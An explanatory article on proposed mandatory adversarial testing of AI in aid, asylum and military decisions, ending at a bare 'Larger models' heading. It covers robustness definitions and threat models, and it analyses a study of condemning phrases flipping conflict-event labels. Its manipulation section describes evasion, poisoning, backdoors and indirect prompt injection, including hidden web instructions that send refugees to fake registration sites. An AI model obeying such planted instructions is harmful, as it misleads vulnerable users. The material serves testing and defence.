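# Mandatory adversarial testing of AI before its use in humanitarian and security decisions

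## The systems, the decisions they inform and the proposal to test them

Mandatory adversarial testing is a proposed rule for artificial intelligence in humanitarian and security work. It would bar aid agencies, government departments and armed forces from using an AI system's output in decisions about people's safety until evaluators had tried to manipulate the system and recorded how well it resisted. The testing is called adversarial because the evaluator plays someone who wants the system to give a wrong answer. Ordinary testing measures how often a system errs on the material it usually receives, so a system can do well on it and still fail badly when someone tries to mislead it.

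Many people have reasons to deceive in humanitarian and security work. An army may want the public record to show a killing as a battle, and a local official may want a district to look hungrier than it is. In war, the other side has strong incentives to deceive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have charged with protecting people in armed conflict, says in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that AI systems are especially prone to failure where opponents tamper with data or exploit weaknesses.

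AI use has meanwhile grown faster than the rules for it. *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research* (Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala) cites Humanitarian Leadership Academy figures for 2025 showing that about 70% of humanitarian workers used AI tools every week, while fewer than a quarter of organisations had a formal AI policy. Much of that use is drafting and translation, where a mistake does little harm. The proposal covers the smaller set of systems whose output influences who gets aid, protection or asylum, or who is put on a target list.

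### Classifiers, language models and decision support

Most of these systems depend on machine learning. Developers give a program many past examples instead of writing out rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. It then applies the resulting pattern to new material.

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An email spam filter is a classifier with two labels. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave their models six labels for reports of political violence: violence against civilians, battles, explosions, protests, riots and strategic developments (important events that are not themselves violent). The classifier returns a single label even when a report is muddled or fits two of them.

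A language model is a program that has processed a very large body of text and can estimate which words fit in a given place. Chat assistants use these estimates to build their answers a piece at a time, so an answer can be fluent but wrong. A language model can also work as a classifier. A user can paste in a report and ask for one of the six labels, or developers can train a smaller model further on labelled examples so that it only assigns labels.

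ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protest around the world, runs a model of the smaller kind. It sorts the written notes on each demonstration into crowd-size categories. Where the notes and the source contain no figure, the default label is "small", because ACLED judges that to be the most likely size. The default is reasonable, but a government could make protests look smaller in the data by keeping crowd figures out of the press, without tampering with the software. ACLED limits the damage by recommending the label only for analysis of large numbers of events and referring readers to the notes for any single protest.

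A decision-support system is software that ranks, classifies or recommends while a person formally decides. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* defines the military version as a system that combines inputs such as satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds or mobile phone signals and presents analyses, recommendations and predictions to a decision maker. That person is supposed to be the safeguard. The ICRC doubts that this always works, because people under pressure tend to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias.

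### Five uses

**Recording violence.** Analysts in governments, aid agencies, banks and newsrooms act on databases of violent events compiled from news articles and field reports. People still do most of the compiling at the large databases. ACLED, which publishes more than 375,000 events a year, insists that researchers do the coding and that AI cannot replicate it. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, tested automated tools for its Global Terrorism Database in two experiments, one on grouping articles that describe the same attack and one on extracting the details of each attack. The tools were less accurate than people but reduced the manual work, and results like this lead organisations with shrinking budgets to adopt such tools.

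**Forecasting crises and allocating aid.** These systems make predictions from large amounts of statistical data, and planners use the predictions to decide where to send money, food and staff. The ICRC's *Humanitarian Principles and Ethical Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives several examples. The Danish Refugee Council uses openly available data to forecast displacement one to three years ahead in countries including Nigeria, Myanmar and Sudan. The UN refugee agency's Project Jetson predicted the movements of displaced Somalis a month ahead; after its first year, the predictions were accurate for eleven of the country's eighteen regions. The World Food Programme's HungerMap LIVE tracks and predicts food security worldwide in near real time.

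**Answering displaced people's questions.** The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, has piloted AI agents in eight countries through its Signpost information service, and it is developing an assistant called ALMA for refugees and other newcomers to the United States. Users ask about matters such as documents or access to a service. In early pilots the answers met the organisation's quality standards roughly 75% of the time and staff productivity rose by nearly 70%, but a person had to review each answer before it went out. In some places the agents now deal directly with the public, so displaced people act on answers they are badly placed to check.

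**Assessing asylum claims.** The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has two tools for its caseworkers. One summarises the transcript of an asylum interview, which can exceed 50 pages. The other answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country by searching the ministry's own policy notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) estimated that the summaries saved 23 minutes a case and the search tool 37. Specialists checked every summary in the pilot and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete before any caseworker relied on them. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by a campaigner and a university researcher, reports that the search tool was fully rolled out in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. It adds that applicants do not learn that AI has summarised their interview and cannot correct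 the summary.

Ministers and campaigners disagree about how much the summaries matter. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) calls the summary tool an aid and points out that officials must read all the evidence in a claim. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the output against the original. Both can be right, because an official may read the whole transcript but still be influenced by the summary they read first.

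**Identifying and ranking targets.** Armed forces use decision-support systems to help identify people and objects, choose weapons and estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, as the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) describes. They also use them to help decide whom to detain and for how long. A commander or an intelligence officer acts on the output, often quickly, since speed is much of the reason for buying the system. The would-be manipulator is an organised enemy with money, technical staff and long practice in camouflage and decoys.

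### One report, from a village to a decision

Suppose shooting breaks out at the edge of a village before dawn, and five people are dead by sunrise. Residents tell a local radio reporter that soldiers fired on unarmed farmers. An army spokesman tells a newspaper in the capital that a patrol came under attack and fired back. The steps described next are the ones ACLED (2023) sets out for its own data.

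Either side can interfere before anyone writes a word, by frightening witnesses, closing the road to reporters or getting its own version out first. Testing the software won't prevent this, but it can show how much the output depends on whose version the software receives.

The two stories then enter the pool of published sources. ACLED researchers check a fixed list of these sources each week, and the organisation draws on more than 5,000 in over 100 languages. Some are known to be biased, and ACLED's *FAQs* (2023) openly address why it uses them. The World Bank's *Conflict Location and Trends Monitor*, a tool built on the same data, notes that many events appear in several reports with differing details, and that researchers extract only the factual information. A party with influence over a few outlets could plant its account in all of them, making one claim look like several independent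 ones.

A researcher then codes the event, recording who did what, where and when, and choosing the event type. This event was violence against civilians by the residents' account and a battle by the army's. A trained researcher who knows the region can notice that the newspaper merely reprinted a press release. A classifier doing this job has only the wording and what it learned in training, so whoever writes the account can change the label by changing the words. Muki and Owolabi tested for this weakness on events from Nigeria and Cameroon.

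The researcher, a research manager who compares entries across the region, and a final reviewer then each review the entry. Software checks the formatting before the entry goes online. ACLED can still change an entry after publication. When nobody knows who carried out an attack, it records an "unidentified armed group" and replaces that name if, for instance, a group later claims responsibility. A false claim made weeks later is therefore another way to get false information into the data, and an easier one if an automated system processes the updates.

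Finally, people outside the organisation that checked the entry use it in maps, dashboards and forecasting models, and they may never see the original notes. An aid agency's protection officer, who decides where staff should go to help civilians at risk, opens a map of attacks on civilians over the past three months. If the event in the village was labelled "battle", it does not appear on that map. One label will seldom change a budget, but a consistent bias across hundreds could, and Muki and Owolabi warn of this effect on the distribution of resources and protection. The ICRC describes the same problem in military planning, where several systems may feed one decision and an error in one can spread to the others. Anyone who can alter the data between the database and the map has a last chance to interfere, as does anyone who knows which number triggers a payment.

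### The proposal

In its simplest form, the proposal is that nobody should use an AI system in decisions of this kind until evaluators have tested it against deliberate manipulation. The Home Office pilots show how this differs from ordinary testing. The ministry set six questions for its evaluation, on productivity, decision quality, unintended consequences, cost, how users felt and whether the tools supplied the necessary information. These are sensible questions about a tool meant to save time, but none of them covers deliberate attempts to make the tool go wrong. An adversarial evaluation of the search tool would examine, for example, whether misleading material in a country document could change the answer a caseworker receives.

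Researchers, a humanitarian organisation and a US Senate committee have all called for such testing. Muki and Owolabi, who study conflict data, want it to be mandatory for models that label conflict events, because they are concerned about manipulation through wording. In preliminary recommendations of April 2025, the ICRC asked developers of military decision-support systems to test them in conditions that include an adversary's likely deceptions. It also asked armed forces to use these systems only for tasks and contexts in which they have been "specifically and rigorously tested". In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require military AI to work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). None of these three proposals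 would cover an asylum tool or a chatbot for refugees.

Turning the idea into a rule means settling five questions:

- **What do evaluators test?** They could test the model alone, or the model together with its sources, its updates and the people who read its output. The village example has several points of entry that a test of the model alone would miss.
- **What counts as passing?** Every one of these systems makes mistakes when nobody is interfering, so a pass cannot mean that no attack ever succeeds. Someone has to decide how much failure is tolerable, and for which decisions.
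- **Whom does the rule bind?** The company that builds a model, the agency that adapts it and the official who relies on it may be in three different countries, and some of the users are armies.
- **Who runs the tests?** Developers know their systems best and have the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders may lack access, security clearance or knowledge of the local conflict.
- **Is compulsion justified?** Testing costs money and time, and in a famine or a sudden displacement a delay can itself cost lives. A defender of the rule has to show that the harm it prevents is greater than the harm of waiting, and that voluntary testing would not achieve the same.

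## What adversarial robustness means

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system's output stays correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs, data or surroundings to change that output. To be testable, the definition must also state which changes the system has to withstand, because any output will change, often rightly, if the input changes enough.

### The definition

Take an input x, such as the residents' account of the shooting in the village, and its correct answer y, here "violence against civilians". Call the system f, so that f(x) is the label it returns. Let A(x) be the set of permitted changes: every altered version of x that the system ought to handle, together with x itself. The system is robust at x if

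f(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x),

where x′ stands for any one version in the set. If A(x) holds a hundred rewordings of the account and the system returns "battle" for one of them, it is not robust at x, whatever it does with the other ninety-nine.

A system's overall robustness score is the share of test inputs on which it is robust, and this can be low even when the flip rate, the share of rewordings that change a correct label, is also low. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reports correctly, and each of those 90 has ten permitted rewordings. For 30 of the reports, exactly one rewording produces a wrong label. Only 30 of the 900 rewordings change the label, a flip rate of about 3%. But someone who can try all ten rewordings of each report can cause an error on a third of the 90, so the classifier is robust on only 60 of the original 100.

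The meaning of robustness depends on what A(x) contains. If it contains only x, robustness is the same as accuracy. If it adds only misspelled versions of x, a system can pass and still fail when someone changes an adjective. If it contains every possible text, including reports of quite different events, only a useless program that always returns y could pass. A buyer therefore can't tell what a supplier means by "robust" unless the supplier states the set.

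The words "for every" also limit what a test can prove. One failure shows that the system is not robust at x, but showing robustness by testing would require trying every member of the set, which is impossible for most realistic sets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, points out that modern cryptography often rests on proofs of security and that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no equivalent. Engineers can prove robustness for some models and some kinds of change, but the proofs require a lot of computation, and the usual evidence is a record of attacks that failed.

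### Threat models

The permitted changes should follow from a threat model, a written statement of who might manipulate the system, what they want, what they can access and how much effort they can spend. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system give wrong answers, stop it from working, obtain private information or, if the AI generates text or images, bypass the owner's restrictions. Capabilities range from sending ordinary queries to controlling the training data, the documents a system retrieves or the model itself.

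An attacker's knowledge of a system ranges from none (a "black-box" attack) to complete (a "white-box" attack). White-box tests show the worst case, but black-box attacks are more practical, since they need only a normal user's access. Keeping a system's design secret is a weak defence, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an input that a classifier gets wrong.

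Three manipulators from the earlier examples would give an evaluator three different sets:

| Who | What they want | What they can reach | Effort | What A(x) should contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army press office | "Battle" in place of "violence against civilians" | Its own statements and friendly newspapers | One writer, a few drafts | Rewordings and changes of attribution |
| Local official | A district that looks hungrier than it is | Survey figures before they leave the district | Some local staff, a few weeks | Plausible false figures |
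| Opposing army | Vehicles that the system misses | The ground that the sensors observe | Technical staff, months | Camouflage and decoys, in varied light and from varied angles |

An opponent need not be sophisticated. In a case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages built to steal passwords) had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by people who had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing optimal changes.

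### Four kinds of manipulation

The most direct method, which researchers call evasion, is to alter the input of a system already in use. ID.me, a company whose face recognition several US states used to check unemployment benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to get past its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or video) or presented pictures of someone else. People could use the same methods against an aid agency that registers recipients by face. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, describes patches on soldiers' uniforms that make an autonomous weapon classify the soldiers as civilians.

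In data poisoning, the manipulator acts earlier, planting false or misleading material where the system will learn from it or retrieve it. The input x stays the same, but the system f changes. The definition still works if the permitted changes apply to the data, so that a system built on the altered data must still return y for x. For example, an armed group that wants to keep aid convoys out of a district could feed local outlets false reports of attacks there, knowing that a displacement forecast learns from the news. The US Defense Department has used gig workers to label images for a drone project, which Kwik cites to show how many outsiders can handle military training data.

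The hardest form of poisoning to catch is the backdoor, which leaves the system working normally until it meets a trigger the attacker chose in advance. Good results on ordinary tests therefore don't rule out a backdoor. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, testing against every possible trigger is not feasible.

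Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a language model retrieves. It works because the model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. A web page could carry a hidden instruction that makes a refugee information assistant send users to a fake registration site. A document posted online could make an intelligence analyst's summarising tool leave out every mention of a particular unit. The person harmed is usually the user, who typed nothing unusual. The Home Office's search tool is less exposed than one that searches the open web because it searches only the ministry's own notes.

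Extraction attacks target the private data a system holds. A stranger may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and if that data was a register of rape survivors or political refugees, being listed in it is dangerous. An opponent who reconstructs the training data of a military model learns which situations that data leaves out, and so where the model is likely to fail. The formula does not cover extraction, because a system can return y every time and still leak its records. An evaluator therefore has to test for leaks separately.

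### Accuracy, ordinary change, security and fairness

Accuracy describes a model's average performance, while robustness describes its performance in the worst case. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's otherwise capable image classifier labelled a rifle, with about 90% certainty, even when they turned it around. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. When Muki and Owolabi tested models on events from Cameroon, the general-purpose model Gemma was the least accurate, at 62%. Yet in seven of eight kinds of rewording its labels changed less often than those of Mistral, which was 70% accurate, and in the eighth neither model's labels changed. Such consistency is not robustness, because a model that keeps giving a report the wrong label had already failed before anyone altered the report. Improving robustness can also reduce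 accuracy, because training a model on manipulated examples usually makes it somewhat worse on normal ones.

Data also changes without anyone intending it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine whose images look different from the ones a model was trained on. Dirt on a sensor or a slow change in the landscape has the same effect. A satellite-image model could cope well with dust and seasons and still miss a lorry that someone has hidden under a painted sheet.

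Muki and Owolabi trained a model, AfroConfliBERT, on African conflict reports, and none of their rewordings changed its labels in the Cameroon test. But when they examined 20 events closely, a punctuation mark had the most influence on the label in 40% of them. They suspect that the model's steadiness comes partly from memorised formatting. If so, a new house style for event notes might change its labels more than propaganda does.

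In the EU's AI Act, as Nolte and colleagues explain, "robustness" refers to unintended errors and faults, while "cybersecurity" covers deliberate manipulation. An official who asks a supplier for proof of robustness under the Act may therefore get evidence about how the system handles faults such as dirty sensors, rather than deliberate attacks.

Conventional IT security keeps intruders out of networks, servers and accounts. The National Academies call it the first line of defence and warn that break-ins may be a larger risk than attacks specific to AI. But an opponent who paints a vehicle or rewrites a press release doesn't need access to the network, so even a perfectly secure server can produce the wrong label. Conversely, even if no wording could mislead the classifier, someone with a stolen password could edit its labels in the database.

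Fairness concerns how errors fall on different groups. AfroConfliLLAMA, the other model that Muki and Owolabi trained, resisted rewording well. No kind of change moved its labels significantly more often than harmless control changes did. But in Nigeria it recognised attacks on civilians 6.6 percentage points less often when state forces had carried them out. A classifier could also be fair without being robust, if either side could sway it equally easily.

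The paper puts more weight on a larger gap. In Nigeria, both of its models applied the label "violence against civilians" to state forces about 31 percentage points less often than to other armed groups. This is weaker evidence of unfairness because the comparison doesn't account for whether the labels were right. Both models agreed with the human coders on 97% of the Nigerian events, so most of the gap must already be in the coders' labels.

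### Does "violating human rights" change the facts?

The definition requires y to be the correct answer for every x′ in A(x), not only for x. Otherwise the test penalises a system for answering correctly. This condition is easy to meet with images, because an evaluator can alter pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Text does not allow such imperceptible changes. As Vassilev and colleagues put it, adversarial text has to respect meaning, and people disagree about meaning.

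Muki and Owolabi inserted phrases such as "violating human rights" into event reports and treated the facts as unchanged. That phrase produced their highest flip rate, though from only six insertions. ACLED (2023) defines a battle as a violent interaction between two organised armed groups, and violence against civilians as an organised armed group deliberately harming unarmed non-combatants. Suppose a report states that soldiers fought separatist gunmen for two hours. Adding "violating human rights" should not change the label, because both sides are still armed. Now suppose the report states only that soldiers killed five men near a market. The men may or may not have been armed, and the added phrase is some evidence that they were not. A careful analyst might change the label, and a system that did the same would not have failed. Whether an insertion belongs in A(x) can therefore depend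 on the report.

Other changes in the study raise the same doubt. Adding "on Tuesday" doesn't affect what kind of event a report describes, but replacing a plain verb with "engaged" suggests that both sides fought. Changing "killed" to "did not kill" reverses the facts, so a new label may well be correct. Whether adding "using excessive force" should change the label depends on how detailed the labels are, because the ACLED codebook lists "excessive force against protesters" as a subtype of protest. Adding the phrase to a report of a protest doesn't change which of the six main types is correct, but it strongly suggests a different subtype.

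An evaluator can settle most of these cases by giving the altered reports to trained coders who have not seen the originals, and keeping only those for which the coders still choose y. If the coders cannot agree on a report, it should not count as a system failure.

Testers must still choose whether y means what happened in the village or the label that the text supports. The army's press release describes a battle. If y is what the text supports, a classifier that returns "battle" is correct, and a false record passes the test. If y is what happened, the classifier is wrong, but no program that receives only the press release could reliably do better. Tests of wording measure resistance to spin, but protection against an outright lie requires a second source, so a test for it must cover how the whole system gathers and compares reports.

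### Is a family that adjusts its answers an adversary?

Suppose an aid agency uses a questionnaire to decide who qualifies for cash, and a family with two goats reports none because a neighbour with goats got nothing. If the rule excludes goat owners, the correct answer is "not eligible", but the system returns "eligible". Formally, this is a successful manipulation, and the false form belongs in A(x). The formula has no term for motive, so the same form is treated identically whether it comes from a hungry family or a fraud ring.

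Many adjustments are not manipulation. A mother who learns that illness counts and then mentions a sick child she had left out makes the form more accurate. A family that sells its goats to qualify has changed its circumstances, so the correct answer changes too. No robustness test will detect that the rule has made that family poorer.

When thousands of families learn a rule and adapt to it, the result resembles what Nolte and colleagues call a feedback loop more than an attack. They class feedback loops with ordinary changes in data, and give the example of film recommendations that gradually change what viewers like. The AI Act's provision on attacks also refers to "unauthorised third parties", a term that poorly describes applicants who fill in their own forms.

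The threat model should include false answers from applicants, because money paid to the wrong household can't go to another. In this test, "adversary" describes a role and doesn't accuse anyone. How the agency uses the results matters more than the term. If it makes the system stricter about poor families' answers, the system will probably reject more honest families, who may go hungry as a result. Evaluators should therefore report wrongful refusals alongside successful manipulations.

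### Is a civilian who hides from recognition attacking anyone?

If a woman in an occupied town wears a scarf with a printed pattern that stops a surveillance system from detecting her, an evaluator would call this a successful evasion attack. In the law of armed conflict, "attack" has a narrower meaning that requires violence, and lawyers increasingly judge whether an act is violent by its effects. Using a printed pattern can therefore count as an attack if it causes someone else's weapon to fire.

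Kwik sorts countermeasures by what the user hopes to achieve:

| Aim | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|
| Make the system strike its own side | Yes |
| Make it strike civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Make it waste fire on anything else | If the user can reasonably foresee harm |
| Make it miss people or objects | Normally not |
| Make it less accurate in general | If the user can reasonably foresee harm |

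In uncertain cases, the test is whether the harm was foreseeable. This is stricter than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, which transfers an attacker's duties to someone who intends to make a weapon indiscriminate but not to someone who only foresees that result. Kwik argues that the operator often cannot see the manipulation, so unless the duties pass to the person responsible for it, nobody is protecting civilians. Poisoning is less likely than a backdoor to count as an attack, because someone who poisons a system seldom knows when or where it will be used, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose when it takes effect.

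The scarf belongs in the row about making a system miss people. Kwik writes about warring parties, so applying the analysis to a civilian extends it slightly. Hiding reduces the violence the system causes, and even soldiers may lawfully use most countermeasures as ruses. On another reading, serious damage to an army's operations or capacity is enough. That reading draws on a description of hostilities as acts "designed to harm the adversary", but a woman avoiding cameras for her own safety does not intend such harm. The answer could change if she could foresee that her pattern would make a weapon fire at the people beside her.

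A soldier who uses a pattern to make a system label him "civilian" may also be committing perfidy, which the law forbids and which includes feigning protected status to deceive an enemy. Kwik leans towards the view that only a human can be the victim of such deceit, since a machine just executes its programming. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator believes the false label and calls off a strike. A civilian who uses the same pattern does not raise this problem, because the label is true.

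The force that operates the system must keep monitoring it and making it resilient to manipulation that the force can foresee and identify, regardless of who counts as the attacker. Tests of a targeting system should therefore include patterns like the one on the scarf, whatever the wearer's legal position. Such tests are also in the wearer's interest, because any estimate the system makes of civilian harm leaves out people it does not detect.

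## Evidence that these systems can be manipulated

A system is fragile if its output changes when it should not, and manipulable if someone can cause the particular change they want. Fragility is easier to measure, because a researcher only has to alter an input and count how often the output changes. To show manipulation, a researcher has to make the system give a wrong answer chosen in advance, or find a real propagandist's material in its output.

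Someone who can practise on a fragile classifier can learn to manipulate it. An army press officer, for example, could run a dozen drafts of a statement through the classifier and keep one that comes back as "battle", without understanding how it works. Four of the six models that Muki and Owolabi tested are free to download, so anyone could practise on them.

Their study, published in June 2026, calls for mandatory testing of models that label conflict events. The figure in its abstract, that condemning phrases changed up to 66.7% of labels in Cameroon, is likely to be the most quoted but is based on a single report. A less striking result from Nigeria is better supported.

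### How the experiment worked

Muki and Owolabi sampled 1,000 events from each country that ACLED had recorded between 2020 and 2024. State forces were the actor in half of them and other groups in the other half. Each event comes with a short description written by an ACLED researcher. The models used this description to classify the event as one of the six event types, and a classification counted as correct if it matched ACLED's.

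The four general-purpose models were Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMo 2, each with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The authors picked small models because they are quick and cheap to run, and an aid agency might pick one for the same reasons. They made the other two models by training existing ones on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa. AfroConfliBERT was built from a model already specialised in conflict text, and AfroConfliLLAMA from Llama.

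The adapted models labelled 94 to 97% of events correctly, and the general-purpose ones 62 to 79%. The adapted models did better partly because they had been trained on notes in the same house style as the test. All six models ran on settings that make their output repeatable, so any change in a label after an edit was caused by the edit.

### Errors before anyone interferes

The study first looked at mistakes on unaltered notes, particularly confusion between battles and violence against civilians. It uses the term "false legitimation" for cases where a model labels an attack on civilians as a battle, because the label makes an unlawful killing look like combat. The reverse, labeling a battle as an attack on civilians, is called "false illegitimation".

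Gemma labelled 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles (18.29%) as violence against civilians, an error called false illegitimation, but labelled none of 362 attacks on civilians as battles. In Nigeria, the rates were 11.25% and zero. Llama showed the same pattern at roughly half the rate. Mistral and OLMo made both types of error, with false illegitimation clearly more common only in Cameroon. Both adapted models had rates below 1% for each type of error.

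A model that readily applies "violence against civilians" to anything violent will seldom miss a real case, so Gemma's zero is not a sign of careful reading.

The lean also depends on how a user sets up the model. Adding three worked examples of each event type to the instructions reduced Gemma's excess of false illegitimation over false legitimation in Cameroon from 18.3 percentage points to 4.0, but with five of each type it rose to 8.1. OLMo's excess was 2.5 points with no examples, 1.6 with three of each type and 10.4 with five. A result for OLMo is therefore weak evidence about an organisation's system unless the organisation uses the same instructions.

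This part of the study is evidence of bias, not of manipulation, because nobody was trying to mislead the models. But a manipulator could learn from it which way the models are already biased. Gemma's bias would make it somewhat easier for a rebel group to get a firefight recorded as a massacre, and harder for an army to get a massacre recorded as a firefight.

### What the added phrases did

Muki and Owolabi then edited the notes in eight ways. They excused the actor ("in self-defense"), condemned the actor ("unprovoked"), attributed the account to a source such as state media, made the violence sound more intense, replaced the verb, renamed the actor, negated the action or removed the place name. For comparison, they also made neutral edits, such as changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "said" to "stated". These controls are needed because an unstable model may change its label after any edit.

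The table gives the main results for single phrases, pooled over all six models. The p-value is the probability of a gap from the neutral controls at least as large as the one observed, if the phrase had no more effect than the controls did.

| Phrase | Country | Labels changed | Flip rate | Neutral controls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unprovoked | Nigeria | 24 of 114 | 21.1% | 4.4% | below 0.001 |
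| using excessive force | Nigeria | 22 of 114 | 19.3% | 4.4% | below 0.001 |
| unprovoked | Cameroon | 19 of 114 | 16.7% | 12.2% | 0.373 |
| using excessive force | Cameroon | 17 of 114 | 14.9% | 12.2% | 0.579 |
| brutally | Cameroon | 11 of 42 | 26.2% | 12.2% | 0.045 |
| engaged (replacing another verb) | Cameroon | 3 of 6 | 50.0% | 12.2% | 0.039 |
| violating human rights | Cameroon | 4 of 6 | 66.7% | 12.2% | 0.005 |

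The two Nigerian results are the strongest in the study. A single condemning phrase changed about one label in five, more than four times the rate for harmless edits. That gap is too large to result merely from testing many phrases.

The result for "unprovoked" is less certain than the p-values suggest. The 114 instances come from 19 reports, each run through six models. The six results for each report are not independent, because the same awkward sentence could affect several models, and AfroConfliLLAMA is itself a version of Llama. The 24 changed labels could therefore have come from a handful of reports. The paper's interval for "unprovoked", 14.0 to 29.7%, treats every instance as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

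### The single report behind the 66.7%

The same arithmetic shows that the headline figure rests on a single note. In Cameroon, each model classified 40 notes with a condemning phrase added. That total matches 19 notes with "unprovoked", 19 with "using excessive force", one with "without justification" and one with "violating human rights". The six instances of "violating human rights" were therefore one note classified by six models, four of which changed their label. AfroConfliBERT was not among the four, since no edit changed any of its Cameroonian labels.

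Even if the six readings were independent trials, the 95% interval would run from 22.3% to 95.7%, so the phrase could work about a fifth of the time or almost always. The result also comes from only one report, so how well the phrase would work on another is unknown. It is also uncertain whether "violating human rights" leaves the facts unchanged.

The p-value of 0.005 does not make the result reliable, because it comes from a table of 16 phrases, and each phrase tested is another chance of a fluke. The Bonferroni correction, a standard and rather strict remedy, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.003 here. "Violating human rights", "engaged" and "brutally" miss that threshold, while the two Nigerian phrases meet it.

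The abstract sets the 66.7% for Cameroon beside 34.2% for Nigeria, but the two numbers measure different things. The first is one phrase pooled over six models, and the second is OLMo's result for two phrases together. Counts for each model give a fairer comparison of the countries:

| Model | Nigeria: condemning phrases | Nigeria: controls | Cameroon: condemning phrases | Cameroon: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
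| OLMo 2 | 13 of 38 | 1 of 19 | 15 of 40 | 2 of 15 |
| Mistral | 10 of 38 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 40 | 2 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 | 9 of 38 | 2 of 19 | 7 of 40 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemma 3 | 7 of 38 | 1 of 19 | 4 of 40 | 1 of 15 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 4 of 38 | 1 of 19 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 15 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 3 of 38 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 15 |

Condemning phrases changed about a quarter of the general-purpose models' labels in both countries, 39 of 152 in Nigeria and 39 of 160 in Cameroon. The control edits changed 5% of those models' labels in Nigeria and 15% in Cameroon. Muki and Owolabi conclude that the models weight the same words differently in different countries. The simpler reading is that the models' labels are less stable on Cameroonian reports whatever the edit, which makes the effect of the phrases harder to isolate.

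For Cameroon, no model changed its labels significantly more often under any of the eight kinds of edit than under the controls. The smallest p-value for any model and kind of edit was 0.089, in two cases where labels changed *less* often than under the controls. These results don't rule out an effect from the phrases, because with only 15 control edits per model, the test could detect only very large effects. OLMo still changed 15 of 40 labels, which would worry most people who had to rely on it.

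### Which reports, and which direction?

The researchers appear to have run the phrase test on about 20 reports per country, drawn from those on which the six models disagreed most. They screened out reports they judged ambiguous, but at least one model still differed from the rest on each remaining report. Such reports are close calls for some model, so a small change in wording is more likely to change the label. The flip rates therefore probably overstate what would happen across all 1,000 events. But the parties to a conflict argue mostly over contested events, so the rates may be about right for the cases that matter most to a manipulator.

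A bigger problem is that a flip rate counts changes in any direction. In the Nigerian list of disagreements, Gemma had already labelled 19 of 20 events as violence against civilians. If the phrase test used those events, as the counts suggest, at least five of the seven changes that condemning phrases produced in Gemma moved away from that label. In those cases, someone who wrote "unprovoked" to make a battle look like a massacre would have achieved the opposite. Some changes may have been corrections, because Gemma alone had mislabelled a battle in eight of the 20 events.

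The study shows that changing a report's wording can change its label, but not that a writer can control which label it receives. Muki and Owolabi go further when they write that label flips "can be reliably engineered". To support that claim, they would need to set a target label for each report and count how often the edits produced it.

The results are weaker still for the army press office, the first manipulator in the earlier table of threat models. This experiment therefore offers the least evidence for the manipulation that people fear most, hiding abuses by the state. Such an office would naturally use excuses and attribution. Across all six models, excusing phrases changed 12 of 120 labels in Cameroon (10%) and 6 of 120 in Nigeria (5%), almost exactly the same rates as the neutral edits. Attributing the account to a source changed 12.5% of labels in Cameroon, also level with the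 controls, and 7.3% in Nigeria, slightly above them. OLMo was the exception, with 22 changes in 60 for attribution in Cameroon, though even that was not statistically significant.

The models also read ACLED's notes, in which a researcher has already reduced the sources to a factual description. An automated system that took in press releases directly would process whole pages written to persuade, and results from single phrases don't show whether it would do better or worse.

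### Would a human reviewer notice?

Muki and Owolabi asked the models to explain their labels before and after each change, stating who acted, what they did and why the category fitted. Llama's explanation changed in 97.7% of cases but cited the inserted words in only 18.2%. Mistral's changed in 81.2% and cited them in 8.3%.

Where an organisation relies on a person to check the output, a reviewer who reads a plausible account of actors and actions will usually find no hint that an adjective changed the label. A better check is to compare the label with the one the model gives when the adjective is removed.

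The adapted models partly address the problem. Condemning phrases changed 9 of their 156 labels across both countries, about 6%, compared with 4% for the controls. AfroConfliBERT's reliance on punctuation is still a concern. Punctuation was the strongest cue in eight of the 20 events examined. In the other 12, the strongest cue was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed", as a user would hope. The phrase test was not designed to expose the reliance on punctuation, because none of its eight kinds of edit was intended to change punctuation or layout.

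### Larger models

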